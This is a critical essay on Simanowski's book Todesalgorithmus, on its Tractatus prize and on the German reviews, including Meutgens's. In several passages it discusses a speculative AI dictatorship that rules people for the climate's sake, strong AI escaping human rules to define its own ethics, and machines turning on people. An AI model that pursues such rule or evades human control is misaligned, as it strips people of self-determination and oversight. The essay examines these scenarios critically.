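Even if voters could dismiss the AI, someone would still have to tell it how much beef is a fair share, and whether a Brandenburg farmer gets the same allowance of air miles as a Kenyan one. The goal of "the survival of the species" does not settle such questions. In his 2023 essay for Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, Simanowski writes that it is also unclear whether an AI's values should come from reason or from observing people, and, if from observation, whether it should protect people from their own present bias. He considers agreement on values very unlikely at the United Nations and even within one country. This is a problem for the global AI of 2021, which was supposed to rule by consent. He also rejects the idea of waiting for the AI to compare the competing value systems and propose the best.

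Greater intelligence would not make the ruler kind either. One chapter of *Novozän*, the German edition of Lovelock and Appleyard's *Novacene*, has a title that means "Guarded by machines full of love and kindness". The line comes from a poem by Richard Brautigan and may be partly playful, but Lovelock did expect the machines to be friendly because they would share an interest in a cool planet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Simanowski does not rely on intelligence alone, since his AI protects humans because they have told it to. That makes the wording of the mandate more important, as VIKI follows its law faithfully and still turns on people. By 2023 he was also citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 for the first signs of a strong AI that pursues its own interests.

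Simanowski can answer that he is only speculating, and he lectured on the "fictions" of AI at the symposium in Lech (Philosophicum Lech, 2021). This is a good answer to the complaint that no such AI exists, but the objections about consent and the mandate concern what would follow if one did. A thought experiment has to get those consequences right. The *springerin* essay is also less tentative than the preface, since it says that an AI could certainly enforce people's resolutions in the foreseeable future and leaves open only whether people would want it to.

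Simanowski's emphasis has since changed. In *Fortschrittsfalle KI*, an essay of January 2026, he describes power passing from humans to machines without a vote and without most people noticing. People who have a hammer look for nails, he writes, and people who have an AI look for things to automate. He calls this the cunning of technology. Humans could prove that they are still in charge by using AI only as a tool, he argues, but he sees hardly anyone willing to reverse course and nobody able to. He wants schools to teach pupils to question language models, and he urges people to remain the subjects of their own lives, something the voters in his earlier scenario would have given up in exchange for a habitable planet.

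## The Tractatus prize and the German-language reviews

*Todesalgorithmus* won the Tractatus, the essay prize of the Philosophicum Lech, in September 2020, about half a year after it came out. The Philosophicum is an annual philosophy symposium in the Austrian village of Lech am Arlberg. The jury admired the book as a provocation. Jürgen Meutgens, who wrote its harshest known review, took the AI dictatorship for a serious proposal and advised readers looking for solid argument not to start the book.

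### The prize and its jury

The writer Michael Köhlmeier suggested the Tractatus prize, which the Philosophicum Lech has awarded every year since 2009. Anonymous private sponsors provide the 25,000 euros. According to the press release on Simanowski's award, *PM Preisträger des Tractatus 2020* (2020), the main criteria are the originality of the approach, the quality of the language and the relevance of the subject. The winning book should also contribute to a debate that matters to people outside the field. These criteria don't require the jury to decide whether the author is right, so the award is good evidence that Simanowski wrote an original and readable essay on a timely subject, but weak evidence for his conclusions.

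The prize's current rules exclude academic monographs and admit only original German-language editions from the past year (Philosophicum Lech, *Ausschreibung für den "Tractatus"*, 2026). One author's note names the English collection of 2018 as the winner, but that book would have been ineligible if similar rules applied in 2020.

Simanowski was the twelfth winner. Earlier winners listed in Philosophicum Lech's *Bekanntgabe der Shortlist für den Tractatus* (2021) include the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who won in 2016 for *Resonanz*, and Peter Bieri, who won in 2014 for a book on the varieties of human dignity. *Todesalgorithmus* seems to have been the first winning book mainly about AI.

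The three voting jurors in 2020 were Barbara Bleisch, a Swiss philosopher who presents "Sternstunde Philosophie" on Swiss television; Michael Krüger, a German writer who used to run the literary publisher Hanser; and Thomas Vašek, an Austrian journalist who was the founding editor of the philosophy magazine *Hohe Luft*. The philosopher Konrad Paul Liessmann, then the symposium's academic director, chaired the jury without a vote.

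The same jury draws up a shortlist, which the organisers regard as a distinction in itself. They published one in 2020, but its titles are unconfirmed, so it is unclear which books competed with Simanowski's. The 2021 shortlist had seven books, including ones by Byung-Chul Han and Richard David Precht.

### What the jury praised

Vašek gave the jury's reasons. He began by asking whether hyperintelligent machines can save the world or will one day destroy us because they no longer need us. He said Simanowski had captured the dilemma of AI in a powerful and memorable concept. In his view, the book makes readers speculate about how humans might disempower themselves, and avoids both uncritical enthusiasm for technology and apocalyptic gloom. He called it an intellectual provocation in the best sense and enjoyed Simanowski's taste for ambivalence and paradox, which he thought would probably overwhelm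 any AI.

Nearly all of this praise is for the book's central word, its tone and its author's temperament. Vašek does not mention self-driving cars, the ban on offsetting lives or the climate. He does not say whether Simanowski has shown that nobody can lawfully program a car for a fatal accident, or that people could consent to an AI dictatorship. The organisers themselves add that Simanowski persuades with "stringent" argument, but they give no example.

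Vašek could hardly test the book's argument in a few sentences for a prize ceremony. He judged the book by the standard Simanowski set himself in the preface, that being stimulating matters more than being consistent.

Vašek shows his interpretation in one word, calling the self-disempowerment "drohend" (looming or threatening). In Simanowski's scenario, people give up their power in order to be rescued. Vašek therefore seems to have read the rescue as at least partly a warning, while Meutgens read it the other way.

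### The ceremony and the return to Lech

The organisers postponed the 2020 symposium by a year because of the pandemic and refunded the tickets. They kept the prize, partly to fill the gap that autumn, and Philosophicum Lech promised to stream the ceremony for free. Simanowski received the award on Friday, 25 September, in front of a small audience at the village's sports centre. The organisers put the recording, just over an hour long, online the next morning. Temporal Communities (2020), the Berlin research cluster where he was then a fellow, reported the award three days after the ceremony and gave the title another English translation, "Algorithm of death".

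The organisers invited Simanowski back for the symposium in September 2021. On the evening when the legal philosopher Christoph Möllers won that year's Tractatus, Bleisch talked to Simanowski on stage about his book and the pandemic. She asked whether the scenario was just an intellectual game. According to Philosophicum Lech, he said he preferred to call it "a philosophical speculation" that takes us beyond the obvious and lets us see what is coming towards us if weak AI develops into strong AI.

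The first half of this answer repeats the book's blurb, in which the publisher invites readers to a "philosophical speculation" about the future. The second half goes further than the "what if?" of the preface, because in Lech Simanowski said the speculation showed what was coming. The German word he used, "wenn", can mean "if" or "when", so his sentence can be a conditional or a forecast. Critics can ask only that an imagined AI dictatorship be coherent, but they can also ask someone who forecasts one to explain why it is likely.

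Two days later Simanowski was due to lecture under the title "Todesalgorithmus. Die Fiktionen der künstlichen Intelligenz" (the fictions of artificial intelligence). The title suited a symposium on the power of fiction. The "fictions" could be the science fiction films he likes to discuss or false beliefs about AI. What he said about them is unconfirmed.

### The first reviews and a self-interview

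Three reviews appeared before the ceremony. Matthias Dusini reviewed the book for the Viennese weekly *Falter* in March 2020, Vera Linß for the public radio station Deutschlandfunk in May, and Simon Scharf for the review site literaturkritik.de in September. Philosophicum Lech quotes one sentence from each review in its press release. The organisers chose these sentences to advertise their winner, so they don't show what the reviewers objected to or how they judged the book as a whole, but each shows something about how the reviewer read it.

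Dusini welcomes the essay as a change from criticism in which machines alienate people from their true needs. That description fits the essay's scenario, in which the machine holds people to what they already think is right.

Linß says that Simanowski thinks the use of AI through to its radical conclusion, and suggests that he could indirectly provoke the critical discussion of technology that has always mattered to him. On this reading, the AI dictatorship is meant to repel readers so that they look harder at the software they already obey. This would connect the book with the detective model of media education in the 2018 collection. But Linß writes only that he "could" have this effect, and a reader might equally finish the book more relaxed about giving up control.

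Scharf is more interested in the form. He calls Simanowski's reflections essayistic in the best sense, a potpourri of ideas somewhere between criticism and a vision of the future, but Meutgens dislikes this mixture.

The sociology portal *Soziopolis* also published a review of the book titled *Deus ex machina?* in 2020. The reviewer's name is unconfirmed. The phrase comes from ancient theatre, where a crane lowered a god onto the stage to resolve a plot that the characters could not. It suits an AI that arrives to end the climate crisis. The question mark may express doubt, but the title alone doesn't show what the reviewer concluded.

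In June 2020 Simanowski interviewed himself for the online culture magazine *Faustkultur*. According to the recommendation that the organisers reprint, the piece is an ideal guide to the book, and Simanowski speculates freely about the probable and possible consequences of total digitalisation. Because he wrote the questions himself and could decide how hard they were, the interview is more a statement of his intentions, like the preface, than a review. By coincidence, the first Tractatus had gone to a book with a similar idea, Franz Schuh's memoirs, whose subtitle means "An interview against myself".

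### Did Simanowski mean it?

Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues published Meutgens's six-page review in *Konfigurationen der Zeitlichkeit* (2021), a volume of their yearbook on the philosophy of technology. The review's title means roughly "Just quickly saving the world with death algorithms". Meutgens last checked the websites he cites in early July 2020, so he probably wrote most of the review before the book won the prize.

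Meutgens sums up the book in eight theses, which lead from the junk mail filter to a digital god. He considers whether the book might be ironic but decides it is not, because he finds no other, more factual view of AI behind the scenario. He adds that if Simanowski did intend irony or a warning, every signal of it has failed.

The passages he quotes give reason to doubt this. In one, Simanowski praises the AI for being free of present bias and "as incorruptible as a revolutionary leader". Robespierre, the French revolutionary whom admirers called the Incorruptible, was a leader of the Terror, and a writer who wanted to recommend an AI government would hardly choose him as a model. In another, Simanowski describes humans as the "intermediate host" of reason, which comes into its own in AI. Biologists use this term for an animal in which a parasite lives for part of its development before moving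 to another. The image also shows how Simanowski uses Hegel's world spirit, which, at least within the scenario, leaves humans behind and continues in the machines.

Meutgens's eighth thesis is a quotation from near the end of the book, where people have chosen the AI dictatorship and obey it humbly. Some called this authority God, Simanowski writes, and some called the new happiness paradise. He uses the past tense, as if looking back from a later age, which is another sign that he is telling a story. This fits the speculative design he describes in the preface. Meutgens cites the preface several times but does not discuss the method.

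Still, Meutgens's criticism has some basis, because Simanowski is apparently serious about the climate crisis, human weakness and the failings of democracy, and he draws his fictional conclusion from these premises. Meutgens asks why he gives up so readily on democratic debate about how to deal with climate change. This is a good question even if the AI dictatorship is only a story, because the story depends on democracy having failed. The signals are also easy to miss, and a reader who does not think of Robespierre will see a compliment to the AI.

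Meutgens also accuses Simanowski of recommending China's authoritarian state as a model for the transition to rule by AI. The sentence he quotes describes how a "pragmatic authoritarianism" wins support by justifying itself through the prosperity it creates instead of the self-determination it allows, and "recommends" is Meutgens's own word. In his 2021 *springerin* essay, Simanowski rejected China as a model because it wins support this way. Either Simanowski had changed his mind or Meutgens mistook a description for advice, and the quotation alone is not enough to tell which.

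### The missing debate on machine ethics

Meutgens reports a prediction about self-driving cars that goes beyond the preface. Simanowski expects people to abandon an ethics of strict duties, such as Kant's, because it cannot supply usable instructions for a death algorithm. He expects them to replace it with a model with degrees of wrong, in which minimising harm is a duty that justifies killing innocent people. The German ethics commission had already taken a step in this direction in 2017.

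Simanowski regards even this as a transitional phase. Once strong AI exists, he argues, it will escape human rules and define its own ethics. According to Meutgens, he then simply declares that philosophy has failed. Meutgens writes that a philosopher looking forward to a discussion at this point will be "brutally disappointed". He wanted Simanowski to ask whether Asimov's laws could be the basis of an ethics for AI, and whether a machine can act morally at all if it lacks free will, consciousness and the ability to reflect. Specialists had debated these questions in the same yearbook in 2019, but Simanowski does not engage with them.

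Whether a machine can be a moral agent matters little for the self-driving car, because a human programmer decides what the car will do. The question becomes important when the AI is supposed to develop its own ethics. A system could pursue goals that nobody gave it without having any ethics, so Simanowski needs to explain why his AI would be different.

When Möllers accepted the 2021 prize, he offered a possible defence of Simanowski's loose form. He called his own book more of an anti-Tractatus, because he thinks systematic treatises in political philosophy cannot capture the contradictions of political practice. An essayist may well leave contradictions unresolved and skip much of the literature, but if he claims that philosophy has failed at a problem, readers can expect him to show that he knows what philosophers have said about it.

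### Death algorithm or life algorithm?

Vašek praised "death algorithm" as a memorable concept, but Meutgens thinks Simanowski uses the term to frighten readers into accepting an ecological dictatorship as inevitable. He objects especially to the book's first sentence, which attributes a "killing instinct" to AI, and to the idea that SpamAssassin kills anything. Meutgens suggests that one could just as well call the program a life algorithm, since it only sorts messages and saves people time. He says the same of the fertiliser company Yara's digital farming platform, which combines weather and field data to help farmers produce more with fewer resources.

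Meutgens is right about SpamAssassin. A junk mail filter and a car that chooses whom to hit both sort things, but only the car can kill anyone, and the shared name hides this difference. But his alternative, "life algorithm", is no more neutral. It would suit the advertising of Yara, whose website is his source for describing the farming platform. The usefulness of a farming program also has no bearing on what a car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone.

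"Death algorithm" is a blunt but accurate name for the rule in the car. The term is more problematic later in the book. Meutgens writes that death algorithms pervade Simanowski's AI dictatorship, but he cites no page. If Simanowski does extend the term to a government that rations flights and beef, he makes the second half of the book seem to follow from the first without arguing that it does.

Meutgens ends the review by recommending the book to fans of horror films and to readers who favor authoritarian government. It would probably not suit the second group, because its scenario has no human strongman.

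### Later references

Filk reviewed *Sprachmaschinen*, Simanowski's next large book on AI, in 2026. He introduces Simanowski as a media theorist known for his criticism of digital culture but mentions neither *Todesalgorithmus* nor the Tractatus prize, although Hegel's world spirit appears in both books.

Even so, Filk's assessment resembles the earlier ones. Like Vašek, he values the book as a provocation and admires Simanowski's talent for coining terms. His favourite is the "Verhinderungsbibliothekarin", a librarian who keeps people from finding knowledge by giving them the answer herself, as a chatbot does. Like Meutgens, he finds that the book lacks systematic analysis, and he warns that metaphor threatens to replace argument in the weaker passages. He does not object to essays as such, and he asks whether each speculation makes its subject clearer or more obscure.
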